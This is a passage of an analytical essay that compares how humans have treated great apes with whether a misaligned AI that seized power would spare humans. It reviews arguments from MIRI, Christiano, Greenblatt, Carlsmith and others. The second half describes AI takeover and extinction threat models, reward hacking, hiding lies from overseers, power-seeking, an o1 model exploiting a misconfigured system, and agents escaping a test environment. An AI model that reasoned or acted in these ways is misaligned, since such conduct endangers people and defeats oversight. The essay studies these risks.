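| Western lowland gorillas | Hunting, Ebola | Hunting yes, Ebola no | Hunters and meat traders | Very little meat, more guards | Guards on 23% of the range | 449,300 (2005), 361,900 (2013) |
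| Virunga mountain gorillas | Habitat destruction and poaching, until the 1980s | Partly | Farmers, poachers, animal dealers | Farmland, at least 225 staff | Patrols everywhere, daily guards and vets for most groups | 254 (1981), 604 (2015–16) |
| Tapanuli orangutans | Small farms, hunting, the 2025 landslides | Hunting yes, the rest no | Farmers, owners of the dam and mine, electricity users | New fields, a $1.3 billion dam | Strict protection for 9.5% of the animals | 716 (2021–23), about 658 after the storm |
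| Western chimpanzees | Farming, poaching, mining | Poaching yes, the rest no | Farmers, hunters, mining companies | Land for cocoa and coffee, some bauxite | Parks for 17% of the animals, local taboos | Down 80% (1990–2014), 52,800 left (2015) |

How much people would have to give up to spare the apes varies enormously. Hunters in Gabon would have lost hardly any meat by leaving gorillas alone, whereas the owners of the Batang Toru dam would have had to give up the whole project. Both populations declined anyway. Even when sparing apes requires only a small sacrifice, they aren't safe unless somebody is willing to make it or able to force others to.

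### Yearly rates of loss and recovery

Losses over different periods are easier to compare as constant yearly rates:

1 − (later number ÷ earlier number)^(1 ÷ years)

A loss of 60 percent in 20 years is a constant annual decline of 1 − 0.4^(1/20), or about 4.5 percent. Dividing 60 by 20 gives 3 percent, which is too low because it measures each year's loss against the original population instead of the animals still alive. The error grows with the share of animals lost. In 2016, Plumptre and colleagues used simple division for the Itebero-Lulingu part of Kahuzi-Biega, where nest sightings fell by 96 percent in 19 years, and got 5.1 percent a year instead of about 16 percent.

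*Spatio‐temporal changes in chimpanzee density and abundance in the Greater Mahale Ecosystem* reports that chimpanzees in one part of Tanzania are declining by 2.4 percent a year, and gives a range of 2 to 7 percent for declines reported in great apes worldwide. *Using Deep Learning to Automate Orangutan Nest Detections on Aerial Images* cites assessments that all three orangutan species have declined by more than 80 percent in about 75 years.

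| Population | Period | Total change | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western chimpanzees | 1990–2014 | −80% | −6.5% |
| Bornean orangutans (nests per kilometre) | 1999–2015 | −55% | −4.9% |
| Gabon's gorillas and chimpanzees | 1983–2000 | −56% | −4.7% |
| Grauer's gorillas | 1994–95 to 2015–19 | −60% | −3.6 to −4.5% |
| Captive chimpanzees in the United States | 2011–2020 | −27% | −3.5% |
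| Western lowland gorillas | 2005–2013 | −19% | −2.7% |
| All orangutans | About 75 years | More than −80% | At least −2.1% |
| Sumatran orangutans | 2011–2023 | −19.5% | −1.8% |
| Virunga mountain gorillas | 1981–2016 | +138% | +2.5% |
| Grauer's gorillas in the Kahuzi-Biega highlands | 2003–2015 | +64% | +4.2% |

The order of the steepest declines is uncertain because the data for western chimpanzees are compatible with almost no decline, and another model for Bornean orangutans gives a decline of 2.8 percent a year. Captive American chimpanzees are declining faster than western lowland gorillas mainly because most of their keepers don't breed them.

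Apes can disappear much faster than they can recover. In the highlands of Kahuzi-Biega, the number of gorillas fell from 258 to 130 in nine years, or 7.3 percent a year. Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Grauer's gorilla (Gorilla beringei graueri) and other primate populations*, cite a count of 213 in 2015, still below 258 after twelve years of recovery. Nest counts suggest that the recovery was slower still, at about 2.8 percent a year. Even the most closely guarded Virunga gorillas increased by only 4.1 percent a year, and protection cannot make females breed much faster.

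### Apes disappear faster than their habitat

In several places, ape numbers have fallen much faster than forest area. Western chimpanzees declined by about 80 percent in 24 years, but Degrève and colleagues cite an estimate that their range shrank by only 20 percent, or 0.9 percent a year. In the Tanzanian study, forest shrank by 1.4 percent a year and woodland by 0.3 percent, both more slowly than the chimpanzee population. On Borneo, two-thirds of the lost orangutans disappeared from forest that was still standing.

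Killing is the most likely explanation for most of the gap on Borneo and in much of central Africa, though disease or the break-up of the remaining habitat could explain part of it. Serge Wich, who worked on the Borneo study, said in The Leakey Foundation's *In 16 years Borneo lost more than 100000 orangutans* that orangutans can survive to some extent among plantations and logged forest, "but only when they are not killed."

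The Tapanuli orangutan is different, because its range has almost vanished. *The historical range and drivers of decline of the Tapanuli orangutan* estimates that the species now occupies 5 percent of the range it had in the 1940s and 2.5 percent of the range it had in the 1890s. The range therefore halved in about fifty years and then shrank by nearly 4 percent a year. The study probably overstates the old range somewhat, because it mapped whole watersheds from scattered sightings. But it attributes the losses before industrial clearing to small farms and hunting, so an ape can lose most of its range without large companies being involved.

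### How far people intended the harm

One way to sort the harms is to ask whether the people responsible would have been just as content if the apes had simply moved away unhurt:

| Kind of harm | What people wanted | Examples | If the apes had moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect of taking land or other animals | Timber, crops, ore, electricity, antelope | Plantations on Borneo, bauxite pits in Guinea, snares in the Virungas | Just as content |
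| Killing for food or sale | Meat, money, infants to sell | Commercial hunting in Gabon, mining camps in Congo | Worse off |
| Killing in conflict | Safe crops and safe children | Orchards on Borneo, farms in Guinea-Bissau | Just as content |
| Accidental harm by protectors | To study, show or rescue apes | Human colds at Taï and in the Sangha forests | Worse off |
| Failure to prevent a natural disaster | Nothing from the apes | Ebola, the landslides at Batang Toru | No difference |

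Indifference best describes the first kind of harm, such as that done by the plantation companies on Borneo. A farmer who shoots an orangutan in his orchard is deliberately acting against it, though he would have been satisfied if it had stayed away. A hunter who wants meat needs the ape to be there, as a tour guide does and a plantation company does not. Catching an infant orangutan for the trade nearly always means killing its mother, according to *Disease Risk and Conservation Implications of Orangutan Translocations*.

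Nobody knows how many apes die from each kind of harm across all populations. On Borneo, forest clearance directly explains only about 9 percent of the estimated loss of orangutans. *Changes to Sabah's orangutan population in recent times* cites earlier work suggesting that people kill several thousand orangutans on the island each year, for meat or in conflicts, and eat about half of them.

The record for the Virunga gorillas is more detailed because staff watch most of them every day. Robbins and colleagues list 26 habituated gorillas that people killed between 1967 and 2008. Militias shot fifteen, villagers and poachers killed eight (for example to capture infants, protect crops or get meat), and three died in snares meant for other animals. Most of these deaths were probably deliberate. But vets treated 42 gorillas for snare wounds, and without that treatment accidental deaths might have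 outnumbered deliberate ones.

One kind of harm can also lead to another. *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* cites research showing that conflicts and killings increase near forest that companies have recently converted to plantations, and that villagers tend to hunt more orangutans for meat as the forest around them shrinks. A company that is indifferent to orangutans can therefore still cause other people to kill many of them deliberately.

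The harm that protectors cause by accident is much smaller overall, at least where anyone has measured it. In the Virungas, 17 outbreaks of respiratory disease affected more than 245 habituated gorillas, and 16 gorillas died of such diseases. It is unclear how many of the infections came from people. Preventing all 16 deaths would have raised the yearly growth rate by only 0.4 percentage points, far less than the habituated groups gained from protection.

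Natural disasters are harder to judge as human failures. Nobody had a practical way to vaccinate the gorillas at Lossi in time, so blaming their deaths on indifference would be unfair. At Batang Toru, however, people's emissions probably made the rain heavier, and earlier hunting and farming had confined the Tapanuli orangutan to so little forest that one storm could kill a large share of the species.

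"Indifference, not malice" is therefore half right. The cases show hardly any sign of malice. Robbins and colleagues don't explain why militias shot gorillas, and some of those shootings may have been hostile, but nothing in any of the cases suggests that people wanted to exterminate a species. Indifference describes most people's attitude to a species' survival better than their attitude to an individual animal. The hunter wants to kill the gorilla in front of him and gives little thought to how many others remain. Since each hunter kills so few, he may never notice that the population is disappearing.

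### What the recoveries had in common

The clearest recoveries are in the Virungas, the Kahuzi-Biega highlands, and some well-patrolled sites in western equatorial Africa after Ebola. All of them came late. When recovery began, about 250 gorillas were left in the Virungas and about 130 in the Kahuzi-Biega highlands. Small populations probably helped, because a few hundred animals in a small forest are relatively cheap to guard. They also attracted scientists, charities and eventually tourists. But small populations are also vulnerable, and the chimpanzees of Bossou have nearly died out despite almost fifty years of scientific attention.

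People also earned money from live gorillas in both populations that recovered from hunting and war. Tourism doesn't seem essential, though. WCS's *Largest study ever in Western Equatorial Africa shows gorillas in deep trouble* reports that some gorilla populations have begun to recover from Ebola in protected areas patrolled by guards, and few of those gorillas ever see a tourist. The regular presence of people who want the apes alive probably matters more than where those people's wages come from.

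These people helped mainly by preventing deaths. Robbins and colleagues calculated how sensitive the growth of the habituated population was to small proportional changes in survival and births. Adult survival accounted for 53 percent of the total sensitivity, the survival of young gorillas for 42 percent, and births for 5 percent. The comparison is slightly misleading, because a small proportional change in survival can mean a large one in deaths. For example, raising annual adult survival from 97 to 98 percent would be an increase of about 1 percent, but it would prevent a third of adult deaths. Still, a guard can prevent a death by finding a snare, and nobody has a comparable way to increase births among wild gorillas.

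Protection also has to continue. The highland gorilla population of Kahuzi-Biega fell by half when protection broke down in the 1990s. Intensive protection can also create new needs, such as treatment for the parasites that Petrželková and colleagues describe as possible "side effects" of the mountain gorillas' recovery. Robbins and colleagues add that when conservationists spend money on one species, they have less to spend on others.

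Some populations, such as the chimpanzees of the Fouta Djallon, seem to have held steady without this kind of help, because their neighbours tolerated them and outsiders had little use for the land. Such protection costs less than employing guards, but it may not last.

### What the apes' own behaviour changed

The apes' own actions did not decide the outcome in any of these cases, but they affected how quickly some populations declined. In Kahuzi-Biega, gorillas declined by about 85 percent between the mid-1990s and the 2010s, while chimpanzee numbers stayed roughly the same. In their 2021 survey, Plumptre and colleagues attribute part of the difference to chimpanzees slipping away where a male gorilla would stand his ground.

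Hiding does little to protect apes once the forest is disappearing. In Côte d'Ivoire, where people cleared much of the forest, Marahoué National Park probably lost all of its roughly 1,400 chimpanzees. The mountain gorillas recovered with help from rangers who removed snares and vets who treated the gorillas that got caught, rather than by learning to avoid snares or poachers.

### Neighbouring populations with opposite fates

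Gorillas living near each other, all under human dominance, have fared very differently. In the Virungas, gorillas guarded daily increased, while those protected only by patrols slowly declined. In Kahuzi-Biega, gorillas recovered in the highlands, but surveyors found no sign of them in the eastern part of the neighbouring Nzovu sector. In the Punia gorilla reserve, nest sightings fell by 10 percent in the east and 82 percent in the north between 1995 and 2014.

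National differences among western lowland gorillas look much smaller. Strindberg and colleagues estimate losses of 18.5 to 21.7 percent in each of the five countries they surveyed. But their model probably applied much the same trend to the whole region, which would have hidden differences between countries.

Legal status does not reliably explain which ape populations did well. Kahuzi-Biega has been a national park since 1970 and a World Heritage site since 1980, but it lost most of its gorillas. In the adjoining Oku forest, gorilla numbers stayed roughly stable and chimpanzee numbers apparently rose. Yet conservationists gave Oku little support before 2011, and its community forests gained legal recognition only in 2018. Distance from people probably helped, since gorillas in these lowlands were more common the further they were from roads, up to about 10 kilometres. Oku's gorillas were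 no better able to defend themselves than the park's, but fewer hunters seem to have reached them.

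## Whether an AI with power over humans would spare them

The apes that recovered were saved by some people who wanted them alive and had the power to act on it. Humans under a dominant AI would have no outsiders to help them, so their survival would depend on what the AI wanted. Most writers on this question assume that a misaligned AI has already taken control. Some of them expect it to kill everyone, while others think it would probably let many people live. A few writers instead hope that a superintelligence would care about humans from the start.

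### Death as a side effect

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has one of the bleakest views. Its *The Problem* (2024) states that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Nate Soares, its president, make the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, they argue that the large AI companies are trying to build an AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth.

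In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares imagines an AI that is completely indifferent to people and has a goal that more energy and matter would help it achieve. Living things contain energy that the AI could burn. The Sun has far more, but the AI could use both, and it would consume the living world as long as this yielded more energy than it took. If it also surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze even if the AI never attacked anyone directly.

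An AI might also kill people because, having built one superintelligence, they could build another that might threaten it. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch people closely enough to stop them. These deaths would be deliberate, like those of orangutans that farmers shoot in their orchards. But apes have never been able to create a rival to humans, so people have never had this reason to kill them.

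One objection is that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that cows survive because nobody can yet turn their matter into anything more useful. Horse numbers fell sharply after cars arrived, and many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them.

Another objection is that the AI could gain by trading with people. Economists have shown that a country that is better at producing everything can still gain from trade with a weaker one, because each can specialise. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), answers that this result shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking the other side's land. If the AI could produce more with Earth's sunlight than people could, it would gain more by taking the sunlight than by trading. Mountain gorillas bring in more money than they cost to protect,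 but only because people like them enough to pay to see them.

The argument assumes that the AI would want a great deal. Yudkowsky thinks competition makes this likely, because a company whose AI had modest aims would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also points to o1, an OpenAI model that took a hacking test in 2024. Its target computer had failed to start, so o1 found a badly configured control system and used it to start the computer and have it print the answer. This one case shows that training an AI to solve hard problems can make it persistent in ways its makers did not plan, though it doesn't show that an AI would want the whole Sun.

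An AI that seems kind today might not stay kind. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for fatty foods led people to eat healthily until they invented fast food. He similarly expects an AI's behaviour, though helpful in training, to diverge from what people want once the AI has many more options.

### What share of its resources Earth would take

People who expect an AI to leave Earth alone often point out how much else there is in space. Yudkowsky works out how little sunlight Earth uses. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres by the time it reaches Earth, and Earth intercepts a disc with a radius of 6,400 kilometres. Its share is

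π × 6,400² ÷ (4π × 150,000,000²) ≈ 0.00000000045

or a little under half a billionth. An AI that left a gap for Earth in its Dyson sphere would lose this share of the Sun's output.

Yudkowsky compares asking a superhuman AI to spare humans to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but his wealth gives him no reason to spend $77 on a goal he doesn't share. Likewise, an AI with all the Sun's energy could easily leave enough for humans, but having that much energy wouldn't give it a reason to do so.

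Sparing people might also slow the AI down, because the fastest industrial growth would probably ruin Earth's climate. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback, replied to Soares's post that the delay would be more like a month than a year. A delay has a permanent cost because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. A probe that left today at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light years away. Each year of waiting reduces that distance by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the share of the reachable universe lost per year is about

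3 × 1 ÷ 16 billion ≈ 0.0000000002

or one part in 5 billion. A month's delay would lose about one part in 64 billion. Christiano's own estimate is that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone.

The cost is this small only for a patient AI. At first, nearly all of its factories would be on Earth. If it valued everything 10 percent less for each year it had to wait, then a month's delay would cost it

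1 − 0.9^(1/12) ≈ 0.9 percent

of everything it hoped to gain, which is more than 500 million times the loss to a patient AI.

Whether the AI would pay depends on how much it cares. Let *k* be the largest share of its resources that it would give up to keep people alive, and *c* the share that this would cost. It spares them if

*k* > *c*

If sparing humans takes a billionth of an AI's resources (*c*), an AI willing to give up a millionth (*k*) is willing to give up a thousand times what is needed. But people die if *k* is zero, however small *c* is.

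In the *Transcript* of a follow-up interview with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky largely agrees with Christiano that an AI would need to care only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare people. But he thinks that making it care a little is about as hard as making it care completely. He compares this to running Windows 11 on a computer only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of it.

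### The case for a slight kindness

Christiano thinks an AI could easily come to care slightly about humans even if nobody managed to build that in. People would gladly spend more than a trillionth of humanity's resources, about $100 a year, on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment or honouring gods they doubt exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees no good reason to be confident that none of them would favour the civilisation that created it.

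In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), another exchange with Soares, Christiano adds that people care a little about what weaker creatures want, even creatures with no power over them. Humans have some of this kindness, and they are the only species this intelligent that anyone has observed. As Soares restates the argument, someone who has seen kindness arise once might give it an even chance of arising again. The differences between people and machines might lower this to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent.

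Yudkowsky thinks the differences matter much more. He attributes human kindness to a series of accidents, including people's need to exchange favours with neighbours and their habit of understanding others through empathy. Christiano replies that a long list of possible causes makes kindness look less accidental. AI systems have possible causes of kindness too, because companies train them on human writing and reward them for treating people well. Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano can show how much kindness would survive in a much more capable system.

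Soares also doubts that a slight concern would take a form people would welcome. The book's online companion, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, compares the AI to a conservationist who would remove deadly mosquitoes and painful parasites from nature if he could. An AI that liked people might preserve an altered version of them. Or it might grant every wish and let people ruin themselves, or hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. Christiano answers that most people would try something else if they saw that a creature hated their help. An AI that respected human preferences even slightly could easily find out that people did not want it to kill or redesign them.

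People's treatment of apes gives each side some support. Conservationists mostly leave wild gorillas as they are, apart from treating the sick. But the retired chimpanzees in American sanctuaries will die out in the care of people who wish them well. Soares could add that conservationists have never had the power to redesign a species thoroughly, so nobody knows whether they would use it.

A participant in the exchange suggested that if an AI might have a trillionth part of kindness, it might also have a trillionth part of cruelty, such as a taste for power over others. Christiano accepts that an AI could want things for humans that they would hate. He claims only that it is unlikely to kill them out of complete indifference.

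### How many could die before the rest are safe

Even an AI that later preserved people might kill many of them while taking control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that killing most people would raise its chance of success from 90 to 95 percent. Sparing them would mean giving up 5 percent of everything it hoped to gain, which is 50 million times as much as a billionth. An AI with only a slight concern for people would not give up that much. Once it had won, it would give up almost nothing by sparing the survivors, and it might look after them indefinitely.

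In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs took over. He counts people as dead if the AIs change them beyond recognition without their consent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider effect |
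|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance that many die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, if industrial growth doesn't kill everyone |

The chances of extinction add up to about 25 percent. If humanity survives, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

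0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51 percent

This is an average over very different outcomes. In some of them nearly everyone lives, and in others nobody does.

The estimate for industrial growth depends mainly on how likely the AIs are to care. Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that they would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. They might care themselves, or expect some other powerful being, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them for it. He also gives a 20 percent chance that a slight reason would not be enough, so the chance that a slight reason exists and suffices is

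0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 70 percent

One reader of the notes accepted the reasoning but put the chance of even a slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 percent. Replacing 85 percent with 12.5, the midpoint of that range, lowers the result from about 70 percent to about 10. The dispute is therefore over a guess about the minds of machines that don't exist yet.

Greenblatt gives three reasons why slight concern might not be enough. The AIs might be impatient. They might be competing so fiercely that any AI that spared people would fall behind. Or they might never get around to sparing people. Human organisations, similarly, almost never do a good job of very small tasks that take few resources and are unrelated to their main work.

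In his reply to Soares, Christiano calls conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster could decide which AI wins, even though it gains AIs as a whole almost nothing in the long run. The gorillas of eastern Congo suffered similarly from wars they had no part in.

### What Christiano and MIRI say now

Greenblatt's figures cover what would follow a takeover, not how likely one is. Christiano has become more alarmed about how soon one could happen. He had long expected AI to improve fairly gradually and people to make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon and said that most people could die, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He has since joined the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation.

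In a series of lectures in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance would be about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and hoped that caution would make it much lower. He considered it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable. Even if everyone lived, he said, a takeover would end human self-determination.

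Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano as putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies do not slow down. Christiano thought the risk of losing control within that year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed.

The coin flip is easy to confuse with a figure Christiano gave in 2023, when he put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 percent. The first is the chance of a takeover, and the second is the chance of mass death if one happens. Someone who accepted the coin flip and Greenblatt's estimate would expect about a quarter of all people to die:

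0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent

Someone who accepted the coin flip but thought a takeover would kill everyone would expect twice as many deaths. Greenblatt thinks a difference of this size should not much affect what people do about the risk. Christiano said in 2023 that billions of deaths would be unacceptable whether the probability was 10, 50 or 90 percent.

In a statement last revised in December 2025, MIRI still describes human extinction as the expected outcome and calls for an aggressive policy response to prevent it. Christiano now shares much of this urgency but has not adopted MIRI's argument that an AI would care nothing for people.

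### Whether greater minds care more

A more hopeful view is that a superintelligence would come to care about people because it understood them. *Are We Their Chimps?* (2025), a forum post by someone who works on advanced AI, argues that a capable enough system with broad knowledge would see humans as its forerunners and identify with them, as people identify somewhat with chimpanzees. The post argues that such a system would also want to preserve itself, and so would want to preserve humans if it regarded them as part of its own identity. It treats this benevolence as something that good design could bring out, and doesn't claim that it would arise without human effort.

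Identifying with apes does seem to protect them in some places, as the West and Central African taboos against eating chimpanzees suggest. But resemblance has also harmed chimpanzees, because American laboratories infected them with human diseases on account of how similar their bodies are to human ones. The researchers who did this knew a great deal about chimpanzees. Concern for apes does not seem to depend on intelligence either. People have had modern minds for at least 50,000 years, but organised efforts to save apes are only about a century old, and the villagers who protect chimpanzees because of old beliefs are presumably no cleverer than the hunters who shoot them.

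One reader replied to the post that chimpanzees "don't have a lot of rights". The author pointed to Jane Goodall, the primatologist who spent much of her life defending them. Another reader answered that Goodall's intelligence did not explain her defense of chimpanzees, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. The author then suggested that people have limited attention, so they have to choose what to care about, while a superintelligence could care about far more.

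The Tapanuli orangutans did get attention. Scientists told the Indonesian government about the danger for years, but it went ahead with the dam because it wanted the electricity more. Another reader of the post similarly argued that people care about chimpanzees but would give up chimpanzee lives and freedom for things they want more. An AI with unlimited attention would still have to decide what to do when its goals conflicted with human lives.

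Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has a more practical proposal. In 2025 he suggested that researchers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. A mother is far more capable than her baby, but the baby can still get her to do what it needs. Hinton doesn't assume that these instincts would appear by themselves. He has also called for international institutes to study how to train benevolent AI, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

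Maternal care is stronger than the slight kindness that Christiano describes. A mother will often risk her life for her child, so an AI with a comparable attachment to humans might spare them even if doing so made its takeover less likely to succeed, or might not want to take over at all. Yudkowsky mentions the hope that AIs will "love us like parents" and denies that they would do so automatically. Hinton could agree, since he wants people to build the instinct in.

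The treatment of apes shows how narrow parental instinct can be. People who love their own children also kill ape mothers to sell the infants. Some people do extend parental care to another species, such as the sanctuary workers who raise orphaned apes, but they are few. An AI would therefore need to care for humans in general, and keep doing so after it found things that aroused the same instinct more strongly. *Are We Their Chimps?* acknowledges that even human mothers sometimes neglect or kill their children. Nobody yet knows how to reliably train such an instinct into an AI. Evolution produced it in animals over millions of years, because those that neglected their young left fewer descendants.

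### Divided decisions or weak concern

People care about apes, and saving them would cost humanity a tiny share of its income, yet most populations have declined. If they declined because the people who cared did not make the decisions, a single AI might not have the same problem, since it could act on a slight preference without persuading a ministry or paying a plantation company. If they declined because people cared too little, an AI might fail humans for the same reason.

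Weak concern explains much of humans' record with the great apes. People spend less than two millionths of world output on them, while guarding them all would take about 125 millionths by the generous estimate given earlier. In the terms used above, *k* was well below *c*, even before counting the value of the timber, crops and minerals that people would have to give up.

Protecting the apes would have taken a small share of humanity's resources, but still much more than people cared enough to give. A patient AI would need to give up only a billionth of its resources to spare humans. If it cared about humans only as much as humanity cares about apes, and gave up a millionth of its resources for them, that would be a thousand times what was needed. The decline of the apes is therefore weak evidence against Christiano's argument, because even a concern this weak might be enough for an AI to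 spare humans.

The retired American research chimpanzees are the closest parallel. The government stopped supporting experiments on them only when doing so did very little harm to research, and it now pays for their care although it gets nothing in return. Concern for the chimpanzees was strong enough to protect them only once they were no longer useful.

In other cases people could have spared apes by giving up very little, but killed them anyway. Hunters in Gabon would have lost very little meat by leaving gorillas alone. Many of the people who most wanted to save the gorillas lived far away, and a hunter who met one had no reason of his own to spare it. Humans on average cared somewhat about gorillas, but that made no difference in that part of the forest. The fact that different people made these decisions separately explains the deaths better than the amount of meat at stake does.

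A single AI with one consistent set of goals would not be divided in this way, though it might still neglect such a small task, as Greenblatt warns. But there may well be many AIs. If only some of them cared about people, they would need enough power to restrain the others, or would have to bargain with them. Otherwise people could be like the gorillas in Gabon, whose survival depended on whether the hunter who found them cared.

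## How humans facing AI differ from gorillas facing humans

Gorillas had no influence on how humans evolved and can't make agreements with them. People design AI systems and can talk to them, which gives people two advantages that gorillas lack. People may be worse off than gorillas in other ways, because AI systems could act much faster than people and might need nothing from the living world.

### Humans design and train AI

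The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to humans by chance, whereas people would build a superior machine on purpose (Taipei Times, 2024). Carlsmith thinks this difference weakens the comparison more than doubts about whether intelligence explains human power do. Developers choose what data an AI learns from, what behaviour to reward and where to use the system.

Developers choose how to train a system, but that doesn't settle what it will want. They set up a test, and an automatic process adjusts the system's internal numbers until it does well, so nobody writes out the rules that a modern AI follows. This can go wrong if the test is a poor measure of what the developers want. Carlsmith describes a program that got points in a boat race for hitting green blocks along the course, and learned to drive in circles hitting the same blocks. Another program, trained on people's ratings of how well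 it grasped objects, learned to move its hand so that it only looked as if it was grasping them.

A system trained on a perfect test can still learn the wrong goal. If developers train a system to reach the exit of a maze, and every exit in training has a green arrow beside it, the system may learn to look for green arrows instead. Nobody will notice until it is put in a maze where the arrow is somewhere else. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who passed on their genes, but it produced people who want sex and status and often use contraception.

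Developers can usually fix such faults in weak systems, but this gets harder as systems find solutions that nobody thought of. Cocke recounts in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla* (2026) that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI company. People have far more influence over AI than apes ever had over humans, but not yet enough to be sure what they are making.

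Some critics also argue that people are safer because AI, unlike humans, did not evolve to compete for power. Carlsmith answers that the worry doesn't depend on AI resembling people, because power is useful for almost any goal. Most people never try to start a billion-dollar company, since the effort so rarely succeeds, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Similarly, an AI that seems unambitious while power is hard to get might seek it once it is easy to get. Carlsmith accepts, though, that training an AI not to seek power might be fairly easy, since evolution never selected against power-seeking in humans.

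People can also learn from early failures while they can still correct them. Several countries built fewer reactors after nuclear accidents, and scientists have mostly avoided human cloning. Carlsmith expects similar warnings from weaker AI systems but doubts they will be enough. Penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will notice, so the warnings could stop while the problem remains. Some companies may also go ahead despite the warnings. Climate change remains unsolved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

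### What ants would want from humans

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that even an AI that did what people want would be entirely satisfactory if it were as far above people as people are above ants. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and writes seven short memoirs from the point of view of these humans. The humans have to do what the ants want in the ants' own terms, rather than what humans think is good for ants.

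| Memoir | What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | A disease destroys colonies because the humans never studied disease |
| 2 | Anything that gives them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies in order to kill them |
| 3 | Study the world, but act only as before | They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing new about it |
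| 4 | Study the world and inform the ants, but not intervene | They can't explain infection to an ant |
| 5 | Act on what they know, but only in ways that ants recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not make a fungicide, and many colonies collapse |
| 6 | Anything that leaves ant hills and ant life unchanged | They colonise the galaxy to protect the ants, who stay on Earth |
| 7 | Whatever the ants would want if they understood what humans do | A council argues about it and sends some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light |

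The ants can choose rules they understand, but these stop the humans from giving the most useful help. If the ants allow more, the humans may do things no ant could foresee or judge. In the seventh memoir the ants' wishes hardly matter, because there may be no answer to what an ant would think about relativity, and the council has to rely on its own opinions. Conitzer thinks it therefore matters whether there are objective moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and act well even without sensible instructions.

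The memoirs illustrate a problem but do not prove it unsolvable, and Conitzer says he may have missed some possibilities. The sixth outcome would also satisfy many people. Gorillas in unchanged forests, permanently protected by a galactic civilisation, would be much safer than any gorilla is now. They would lose the chance to become anything else, which most people would mind more than gorillas would.

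Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that a gap as large as the one between ants and humans can't open between humans and machines. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no technology that improves from one generation to the next. Humans went from having neither to having both, a change that can happen only once. People also already have physics, economics and game theory, which apply to any AI, while chimpanzees have no theory of humans. Conitzer replies that we can't be confident that everything important is within human understanding. After a century, physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics.

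Vinding also uses chess to argue that human ability covers a wide range, with less room above it than people suppose. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, a beginner has about 300 points and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882. The best possible program might reach about 3,600. The program would be only 718 points above Carlsen, who is almost 2,600 above the beginner. But the formula for Carlsen's expected score per game gives

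1 ÷ (1 + 10^(718 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.016

or between one and two points in a hundred games. Carlsen knows the rules perfectly and could follow many of the program's ideas if somebody explained them, yet he would lose almost every time. Vinding is probably right that people could understand a superintelligence better than chimpanzees understand people. In a conflict with one, that might not help them much.

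### When a stronger party gains from trade

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humans sometimes say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, asks why they don't, since ants could do useful work. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3, so she supposes people could hire them for $5. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a small carcass, a colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, which is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner would charge much more than $5.

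Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. People can't tell ants what they want or promise them something in return, and an ant might not remember the agreement anyway. If people could explain even a simple deal, such as honey in the garden for ants that leave the house, both sides would gain. AI systems can talk to people, so humans and AI would not face this obstacle.

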